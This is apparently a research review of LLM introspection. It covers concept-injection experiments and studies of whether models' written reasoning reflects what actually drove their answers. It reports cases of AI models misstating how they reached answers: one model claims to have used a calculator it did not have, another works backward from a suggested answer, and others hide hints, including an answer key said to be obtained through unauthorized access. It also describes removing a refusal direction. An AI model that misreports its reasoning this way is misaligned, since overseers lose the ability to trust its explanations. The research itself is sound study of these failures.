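H is uncertainty in bits. With nine equally likely concepts, it starts at log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If a model's answers didn't depend on the injected concept, the mutual information would be zero. The Qwen model in that study reached 1.66 bits under the best of 24 prompts, even though it often answered "programming" or "truth". The researchers read these answers from a layer near the end of the model instead of from its written replies, and the signal weakened in the last few layers. The model also chose from a list, which is much easier than answering an open question. Some of the "apple"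 answers in open-ended trials may likewise come from models that could have picked the right concept from a list.

### Third-person controls and a change of interpretation

A steered model might report an injected thought because the conversation looks strange to it, without any access to its own state. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald gave each model a transcript of the injection conversation, described as taking place between a researcher and another AI model, and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. They injected concepts into the model answering the question, as before. If injections only made the text look odd or made a "yes" more likely, the model should have reported an injection about as often for the other model as for itself.

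When a concept was injected in the early layers, the models reported thoughts in themselves much more often than in the other model. The gap was largest around layers 25 to 35 in Qwen and 40 to 50 in Llama, and it narrowed in later layers as third-person reports became more common. In the first version of their paper, titled *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap as evidence that the models have direct access to their internal states.

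They later lost confidence in this reading. The third-person prompt is much longer because it contains the transcript. So they wrote first-person prompts of about the same length, in which the transcript showed a conversation with "yourself". With these prompts, Qwen's reports at the early layers were about as rare as when it judged another model. The original gap could therefore be due to the prompt's length or its description of a past conversation.

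Next they shortened the third-person prompt by adding a second character called "Chat" to the conversation and asking Qwen whether it detected a thought in Chat. Third-person reports became far more common, though often still less common than first-person ones. The remaining gap is some evidence for direct access, but the result depended heavily on wording and on an unfamiliar conversation format. The revised paper moves the discussion of direct access to an appendix.

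The revision also tests whether injections make Qwen more likely to say yes to any question. Lederman and Mahowald kept the introduction about injected thoughts but asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always answered no without an injection, but with one at layer 30 it answered yes in up to 12% to 16% of trials. Injections therefore make the model somewhat more willing to affirm strange claims, which probably explains some of its reports of injected thoughts.

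When Qwen agrees for that reason alone, it has no concept to report and can only guess. Such trials would add to the count of "apple" answers and make the default look stronger than it is in trials where the model did notice the injection. The ratings comparison doesn't separate the two kinds of trial, because it uses only the injected word and the word the model named.

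## Which injected concepts models notice and name

Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of wrong answers leaves out every concept that the models failed to notice, because a model that denies that a researcher injected a thought doesn't name one. If models tend to miss abstract concepts, their reports will mostly be about concrete ones, even if the models correctly name every concept they notice. Two studies of which concepts models notice found conflicting results.

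### "Justice" in Claude, "garlic" in Gemma

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested Claude Opus 4.1 on injected concepts from five categories of 50 words each: abstract nouns, concrete nouns, verbs, countries and famous people. To succeed, the model had to report a thought before mentioning the concept, then name the concept correctly. It did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", though it had some success in every category.

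The overall success rate, measured on a separate list of random words, was about 20% at the best layer and strength. If Lindsey ran one trial per word in the category test, a rate of 20% would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Two categories would then have to differ by about 16 points to rule out chance, so the ranking of categories is weak evidence unless the gaps were large.

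*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a different pattern in Gemma-3-27B. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts 100 times each and counted how often the model reported a thought, whether or not it named the concept. The average detection rate was 38.2% and the median was 30.0%. Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others.

The concepts the model detected well tended to be concrete and distinctive, such as "garlic" (100%), "thunderstorms" and "scorpions". It never detected some abstract concepts, including "irony", "karma" and "skepticism", but it also never detected the concrete "pillows", "silk" and "mirrors". The pattern is the researchers' impression from the two ends of the list rather than a measured correlation with concreteness ratings. The 500 words are public, so someone who repeated the trials could calculate that correlation.

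Some injected concepts affected the model's wording even when it denied detecting a thought. With "irony" injected, Gemma wrote that the question made it feel like a character in a philosophical joke. Lindsey reports that with the vector for "ocean" injected, Claude wrote that the ocean was calm. In such cases, the wording is better evidence of the concept than the denial.

Macar and colleagues suggest that a concept like "irony" may be harder to detect because it resembles a natural continuation of the model's reasoning. The prompt is about thoughts and minds, so "irony" and "mirrors" fit it better than "garlic" does. A prompt about cooking might therefore make "irony" easier to detect and "garlic" harder. But this idea doesn't explain why Claude did well on abstract nouns, since Lindsey used almost the same prompt.

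### How Gemma detects an injection

To find out how Gemma arrives at a yes or no, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which work like SAEs but rebuild the output of one component of a layer. They scored each feature by how much it pushes the answer toward "Yes" or "No":

score = f × d · (u_Yes − u_No)

Here f is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and u_Yes and u_No are the directions the model uses to score "Yes" and "No" as its next output.

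The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores as candidate *gates*, features that keep the answer at "No" by default. In ordinary text, the top gate responds to words that lead up to an emphatic "no". It is most active when no concept is injected and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept's vector or subtract it.

Other features, which Macar and colleagues call *evidence carriers*, suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common in the layers just after the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds when the injected concept is "granite". Others respond to many concepts and, in ordinary text, to interjections and informal transitions.

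To test these roles, the researchers reset each group of features to the level it has without an injection. They tested naming separately by starting the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting the model finish.

| Features reset | Trials in which Gemma reports a thought | Trials in which it completes the sentence correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 39% | 57.7% |
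| Gates (up to 200) | 10.1% | 46.2% |
| Evidence carriers (about 441,000) | 13.8% | 38.3% |

Resetting the gates eliminated about three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names. The gates therefore matter much more for whether the model reports a thought than for which concept it names. Resetting the evidence carriers affected naming more, as expected if some of them are specific to a concept. Detection peaks when the concept is injected in the middle layers, while naming keeps improving as the injection moves toward the late layers.

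This separation helps explain how a model can correctly report an injected thought but name the wrong concept. If the evidence carriers suppress the gates but the later layers can't recover the concept, the model still has to name something to complete its sentence. Gemma's 57.7% may overstate how well it recognizes concepts, because the injection continued while it wrote and could have pushed it toward the right word, as Lederman and Mahowald found in Qwen.

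Lindsey injected random vectors into Claude, which comes close to testing detection without content. These vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Claude reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it named for random vectors and for reversed concept vectors included "mirror", "water", "home", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", with no clear pattern. A version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes reported thoughts when nothing had been injected, most often naming "apple" and "elephant".

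### Are detected concepts easier to put into words?

Macar and colleagues also looked for a direction inside the model that separates concepts it detects more often from those it detects less often. They split the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, then subtracted the average vector of the 258 below it from the average vector of the 242 at or above it. A concept's position along the resulting direction had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with its detection rate.

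They compared this direction with *verbalizability*, which measures how directly a concept's vector pushes the model to output the concept's name:

verbalizability = largest value of v · uₜ

Here v is the concept's vector and uₜ is the output direction for token t, which can be any single-token spelling of the concept's name, such as "Bread" or "bread". Verbalizability correlated at 0.605 with position along the separating direction, so concepts on the detected side tend to have vectors that more directly promote the tokens for their names.

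The correlation between verbalizability and detection itself was only 0.367. Turning the vectors of poorly detected concepts toward the nearest output words did not increase detection either, so models don't seem to notice concepts because they are easy to name. The verbalizability measure also excludes 81 of the 500 concepts because their names take more than one token. Rare words are more likely to be split into several tokens, so the measure is least informative about concepts with rare names, where a frequency bias would matter most.

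Macar and colleagues think the separating direction distinguishes factual content from uncertainty. It promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about concrete objects had an average position of +2,661 on it, and prompts about abstract concepts −2,777. Concreteness alone doesn't explain these positions, because prompts about coding (+2,526) and science (+2,339) were also on the positive side, and prompts in which a speaker corrects an earlier statement were lowest (−3,468). If Macar and colleagues are right, Gemma might detect an abstract but well-defined concept, such as "algorithms", more easily than a vague one, such as "karma".

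The separating direction also explains only part of the difference in detection. When the researchers gave well-detected concepts a poorly detected concept's position along that direction, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept the position and swapped the rest of the vector, it fell almost as far, to 44.4%. One of the main directions in the rest of the vector runs from concrete concepts, such as eagles and beetles, to abstract ones, such as probability and causality. Pushing the model either way along it could trigger a detection, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to detect abstract content.

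### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect which concepts do best.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 in each of five categories | 50 from Lindsey's main list and 450 others |
| Injection layer | about two thirds of the way through | layer 37 of 62 |
| Injection strength | 2 | 4 |
| Counted as a success | reporting a thought and naming it | reporting a thought |
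| Best results | abstract nouns | concrete, distinctive nouns |

The way the vectors were built probably doesn't explain the difference between Claude and Gemma, because Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's method. Most of Lindsey's 100 baseline words name physical things, such as desks and jackets. Subtracting their average could leave a general signal of abstractness in the vector for "justice", which might help a model notice the injected concept. But that should help Gemma as well as Claude if both studies used similar baseline words.

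Differences in scoring probably don't explain the conflict either. When Gemma reported a thought, it named the concept correctly 46.9% of the time for poorly detected concepts and 66.1% for those with detection rates of at least 90%. Lindsey's combined measure also requires the right name, so a concept detected in 95% of trials would score about 63% on it, and one detected in 20% would score about 9%. That would widen the relative gap between the top and bottom of Gemma's list rather than reverse their order. The naming rates are averages over all kinds of concepts, though, so abstract ones might be an exception.

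Injection strength could matter more. Strengths of 2 and 4 aren't comparable across models, because the vectors they multiply differ in length. When Macar and colleagues moved an artificial vector along the separating direction, detection rose steeply once the vector passed a certain point. A single strength could therefore put "garlic" above the threshold and leave "irony" just below it. The strength that worked also varied by concept in Claude. Testing each concept at several strengths would show whether a model is unable to notice "irony" or only needs a stronger injection.

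The choice of words may be the biggest factor. Lindsey's concrete nouns are mostly everyday objects, such as hats, boxes and pencils, with nothing like "garlic" or "scorpions". They also include "mirrors", which Gemma never detected. The abstract nouns include "evil", "chaos" and "betrayal", and Lindsey noticed that Claude seemed best at abstract concepts with some emotional charge. Both models might therefore notice striking concepts and miss bland ones, regardless of concreteness. However, "trees" is also on Lindsey's concrete list, and Gemma detected it 97% of the time. Testing this idea requires an independent measure of how striking a word is, because otherwise a researcher could call any detected concept striking.

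Finally, the models themselves may differ. Claude and Gemma went through different post-training, and post-training strongly affects detection. The wording of the prompt can also change which concepts a model names. In *Latent Introspection*, a Qwen model choosing from nine concepts identified an injected "death" concept about 6% of the time under one prompt and 89% under another. A ranking of concepts from a single prompt may therefore not hold for other prompts or other models.

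The age of the models is another reason for caution. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's tests, did best, but they date from 2025. Capability didn't strongly predict performance among the other models, so it isn't clear whether successors to Opus 4 and 4.1 notice more concepts, or different ones.

### Information that answers leave out

A model may also carry information about a concept that it denies noticing. *Latent Introspection* injected concepts into a Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so someone reading the model's answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing.

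They then applied the *logit lens*, which converts an earlier layer's activation into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. With suitable prompts, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last few. Adding the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states raised the final probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without one. Information about which concept had been injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17.

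The same document had the opposite effect on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The model answered "yes" 97% of the time when nothing had been injected, and its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. Encouraging a model to report thoughts can therefore produce false reports.

Lederman and Mahowald object that readings from inside a model show only that the injection still has an effect, not that the model recognizes it. *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to identify the injected concept, because the effect could reveal the concept even if the model doesn't recognize it.

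### What training changes

Post-training seems to create the ability to tell injections from ordinary processing. Gemma's base model reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-3.1-32B through its training and found that supervised fine-tuning did not fix this problem, but the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), did. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other.

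Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which can keep them from reporting injected concepts they detect. Macar and colleagues injected concepts into Gemma at half the usual strength and removed the direction in its activations that drives refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate at which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

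Their strongest result came from a *bias vector*, a list of numbers that they added to one layer's output at all times. They trained it on 400 concepts so that Gemma would report and name an injected word, and deny a thought when there was none. On 100 concepts left out of training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, so it must have started at about 25% or lower. Correct reports, which both detect and name the concept, rose by 54.7 points, and there were no false reports. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, naming improved by only 21.9 points, so the vector seems to have helped the model report thoughts more than recognize them.

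The bias vector did not improve other kinds of self-knowledge. When someone else had written one of its earlier replies, Gemma detected this 16.1% of the time with the vector and 36.3% without it. On multiple-choice questions where a planted hint changed its answer, Gemma's written reasoning also mentioned the hint less often with the vector. The vector seems to make Gemma's answers shorter and more assertive, which helps with injected thoughts but not with accurate self-description in general.

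Rivera and Africa (2026) retrained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect injections. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, the model reached up to 95.5% detection and 71.2% identification on concepts left out of training, with no false reports, but it became worse at refusing harmful requests. Training can therefore greatly improve both detection and naming. These rates are averages over all the concepts tested, so they don't show whether training helps as much with abstract concepts like "irony" as with concrete ones like "garlic".

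### Introspection or a response to anything unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that high detection rates alone would not show that a model introspects. They also require that the model's report depend on its internal state in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and that the model represent that state as its own, not merely react to it.

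Some experiments without injection fail the first condition. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models can report how strongly they internally favor a fact they know over a false one in the prompt, such as Paris over Rome as the capital of France. A simple classifier that saw only the names predicted this strength with 50% accuracy, compared with 46% for a Llama model reporting on itself. For a Gemma model, the classifier reached 57% and the model 48%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple properties such as how common each name is. If so, a model's apparent report about a belief could be little more than a response to word frequency.

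Concept injection meets the first condition because the input is the same with and without an injection. On the second condition, Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was unusually large. Nobody would call that introspection, even if the rule were very accurate.

To see what models respond to, the researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model often reported these concepts as injected thoughts. These reports weren't clearly mistakes, since the only other available answer was that nothing had happened. But both models also failed when they could choose between a manipulated prompt, an altered activation and no intervention. Llama performed near chance and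 mostly chose the altered activation, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma-3-27B failed this version too.

These results are consistent with models being sensitive to anything unusual. They are weaker evidence that the models can't tell the two interventions apart, because a model that strongly prefers one answer would fail the test regardless of what it detected. Singh and colleagues conclude only that detecting injections doesn't establish that a model introspects.

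The researchers they criticize agree with much of this. Lindsey had already suggested that the models might use some form of anomaly detection, and did not claim to have shown that models represent their own states as such. *Latent Introspection* doesn't claim this either, but it shows that a negative result can depend heavily on the prompt. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, the same model's accuracy was 55% with a plain prompt (chance is 50%), but between 79% and 94% when the prompt included any document, even filler text.

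Macar and colleagues answer a simpler objection, that injections merely push models toward "yes". Resetting the 200 features that most promote "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection in Gemma, whereas resetting the gates did. Detection also survived when the prompt invited Gemma to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, so Gemma wasn't reporting thoughts just as an excuse to mention the concept. But many different signals can switch off the circuit's default "No", as one would also expect in a general anomaly detector.

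## Whether written reasoning reports the usual method or the one used

When a model can't identify an injected concept, it often names a typical one, such as "apple". It could make a similar mistake when it can't tell how it reached an answer, by reporting the method people usually use. Psychologists had already described this kind of mistake in people.

### Stockings and detergent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The passersby chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

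This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people name plausible causes, since the weave of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its position on a table.

Another of their experiments is closer to a frequency bias. They had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name a detergent and answer other similar questions. Memorizing a related pair raised the average rate of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent" or that their mother used it. At those rates, about half of the students who gave an expected answer after memorizing a related pair would have given it anyway, so Tide's fame may have been the right explanation for some of them.

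Neither experiment shows a concreteness bias, because the reasons people gave were no more concrete than the actual causes. A stocking's weave is as easy to see as its position, and being well known is more abstract than the ocean or the moon. The theory predicts that people will give plausible reasons, which are often familiar but can be abstract.

Plausible reasons can also be correct. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a job application and judged the applicant, while the researchers varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee. Participants' reports of how these details affected their judgment of her intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, but observers who had never seen the application did just as well (0.98). For three other judgments, such as how much they liked her, the participants' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers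 did about as badly.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Critics later objected to the statistics in the job application study, and a reanalysis found signs that participants had some access to their own reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking case doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy, because the usual readings of it mistake what introspection is about. But the comparison with an observer is still useful for language models, because they contain a lot of information about how people usually solve problems.

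### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that is now old, adds two-digit numbers. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to one another and to the output. For 36 + 59, they found two paths:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
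2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer "95" again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method.

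This is the clearest example of a model replacing an unusual method with a familiar one. The explanation is partly right, since the model does seem to have memorized that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Most of those explanations presumably describe carrying, so a model with no evidence about its own method would have good reason to guess that it used carrying.

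But the example doesn't show a shift toward the concrete, because carrying a digit is no easier to see or touch than making an estimate. It also covers only one sum. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks "how did you get that?" may want a way to check the answer, which the schoolbook method provides.

The researchers traced how the model produced "95" but not how it produced the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains itself in a separate computation, which may never use the information behind the original answer. It may also use that information without mentioning it, and a reader can't tell from the text which happened.

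Finding the steps of the schoolbook method in the activations wouldn't prove the explanation right either. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a model that could give a requested digit of a number written in a chosen base. The model's activations contained the intermediate results of a natural step-by-step method, but the path the paper traced to the output did not use them. To test whether a model uses a suspected step, researchers have to change that step and see whether the answer changes.

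### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, unlike an explanation written afterward, can influence the answer, because the model reads its own text as it continues. That reasoning may therefore be part of the method the model used, even when it leaves something out.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of written reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really used the square root of 64. When the researchers suggested wrong answers, it still arrived at the right one.

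In the other two cases, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers don't rule one out because the method can miss parts of a computation.

In the remaining example, the user suggested the final answer was 4, and the last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backward by dividing 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's supposed calculation changed to match it.

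Both cosine examples fit the idea that models report the usual method instead of the one they used. People who need the cosine of a large number use a calculator, and they normally work toward an answer rather than back from one. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate different kinds of reasoning, so the examples don't show how often models make this substitution.

### Hints that models don't mention

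Hint experiments measure how often written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 by biasing models toward certain answers, for instance with a pattern in the position of the correct choices. The models followed the pattern, but their reasoning didn't mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

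Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If it switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint:

acknowledgment rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

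The rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
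| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

In the table, models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than the professor. If they were biased toward reporting familiar reasons, we would expect the opposite, since people often cite experts. However, the answer-key hint also told the model to use the information, which may have made it harder to ignore. The order also depends on the scoring method. Young's other method, which accepted any matching keyword before consulting a panel of models, gave the professor hint the highest rate, 97.3%.

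The percentages are hard to compare across studies for similar reasons. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model.

Someone who reads only a model's final answers can also miss an influence that its reasoning mentions. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

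In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied less obvious influences in 15 open models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also sees signs of the user's political views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browsing history. These signs appear either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search.

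The answers followed the user's preference in 43% to 58% of the trials counted, depending on the condition. In all 15 models, the reasoning less often recorded a decision to follow that preference when the signs were raw material rather than a summary, and when they came from a tool rather than the user. The difference between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B.

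Difficulty understanding the raw material doesn't fully explain the gap between summaries and raw material. In a separate reading test, each of the 11 models tested identified the preference more than 80% of the time, and a gap of 13 to 14 points remained after Gema and colleagues adjusted for how clear these models found the material. A summary puts the preference into words, while a model reading someone's emails has to do that itself. Models may therefore be more likely to leave out an influence that nobody has named for them, but the summaries and raw material also differed in other ways.

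If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. It also argues that searching the reasoning for words about the hint can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its answer.

These experiments also don't show that the reasons models give instead of the hint are more common or more concrete than the hint. A model that follows the professor's hint on a chemistry question might justify its answer with boiling points, which are more concrete than trust in an expert. If it follows the hint on an ethics question, it might appeal to fairness, which is more abstract. Young released the models' outputs, so a researcher could collect the substitute reasons and rate how common and concrete they are.

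### Stated reasons compared with real ones

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, provide some material for such a comparison, because they measured both which details influenced an answer and which details the explanation cited. They changed or removed one detail of a question at a time and measured the effect on the model's answers:

effect = average of D(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to the original)

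D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the answer probabilities stay the same and grows the more they change. The researchers then counted how often the explanations implied that the detail had mattered. A faithful model would most often cite the details that had the largest effects.

One question describes a rich man double-checking the oven temperature for a bake sale while a low-income man asks for help with the measurements, then asks the model who is generally incompetent. Another asks for the best long-term treatment for a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice.

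| Model | Detail | Effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | What the two men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The patient's vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Her refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |

These cases could suggest a concreteness bias, since checking an oven is easier to picture than wealth, and blood pressure is easier to measure than a mental state. Another example suggests the opposite. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never cited gender. They usually cited traits and skills, such as problem solving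 and compassion, which is more abstract than gender.

A simpler explanation for the nursing and bake sale cases is that developers train models not to judge people by gender or wealth, so the models avoid giving these as reasons. That wouldn't explain the medical case, where vital signs may be the usual thing to cite. Matton and colleagues tested 30 questions of each type on models that are now old, and didn't rate how common or concrete the details were.

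### Explanations that help predict behavior

An explanation can leave things out and still say something true about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

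gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. On average, the models' own explanations therefore passed a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test, in which a report has to be better than an observer's.

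Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it made the car swerve into the men. The pedestrians' gender seems to have decided its choice. The principle it cited is familiar in moral philosophy but more abstract than gender, so this case could reflect a preference for familiar reasons but not a preference for concrete ones.

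Models can also report preferences they could not have guessed from ordinary human behavior. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person had random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included examples of the choices but not the weights.

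The researchers then estimated each model's weights from its new choices and separately asked the model to report them. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports, made without the training, were almost unrelated to these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge of what people want does not explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

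These models clearly didn't just describe ordinary preferences, but their reports could still lean toward them. A correlation of 0.5 leaves room for a model to report a strong dislike of high ceilings as a mild one because most people like them. Someone could check this with the published data by fitting

reported weight = a × actual weight + b × ordinary weight

where the ordinary weight is what the original model reported for the same attribute. If b were clearly above zero, the reports would be drifting toward the usual preference. Errors in estimating the actual weights could also raise b slightly, so the researcher would need to allow for them.

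Behavior with an odd cause may be harder to explain than a choice between condos. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for unexpected behavior and edits the prompt to find its cause. Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

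Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behavior, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. Training them to explain the causes in open-ended answers gave mixed results. Models may therefore learn to answer specific questions about their behavior more easily than they learn to name its causes unprompted.

They also tried giving another model information from SAEs, activation oracles or NLAs, but none of these helped it predict the effect of an edit. NLAs can reveal content that a model leaves out of its writing. For edits that changed the behavior, their descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

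### A test with a known unusual method

None of these researchers compared how common or concrete the stated reasons and the real ones were. The idea that written reasoning tends toward common, concrete content therefore rests on an analogy with injected concepts and a few cases such as 36 + 59. Testing it requires a model whose method is known and unusual.

One candidate is Llama 3.1 8B. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the model adds by representing numbers as positions on circles, even when the question is which month comes six months after August. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) places this mechanism in 28 neurons of one layer, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, since numbers such as 6 and 16 are at the same point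 on it.

A researcher could ask Llama for sums without letting it write any reasoning, and repeat the trials with the 28 neurons disabled to confirm that its answers depend on them. The researcher would then ask Llama how it got each answer, first as an open question and then with a list of methods to choose from, since a small model may be unable to describe adding on circles unprompted. Asking it how another model probably got the same answers would show what an observer would guess. If Llama described carrying or counting in both cases, its explanations would show no sign of self-knowledge.

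This test could show a preference for familiar methods but not for concrete ones. To separate the two preferences, a researcher could adapt Plunkett and colleagues' experiment by training several copies of a model to choose between condos, with a different hidden rule for each copy.

| | Familiar rule | Unusual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Choose the larger kitchen | Choose the condo listed on the right |
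| Abstract | Choose the better value | Choose the more cautiously worded listing |

Each copy would explain its choices in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its earlier conversations. People who didn't know which rule each copy was trained on would rate the rules and the stated reasons for familiarity and concreteness. If every copy gave the same reasons as the untrained model, those reasons would be a default. If the reasons changed with the rule but the copy trained on cautious wording talked about shorter listings, that copy would be reporting something real in a more concrete form. The researcher should repeat the test with the model writing its reasoning before each choice, because doing so could change which rule it follows.
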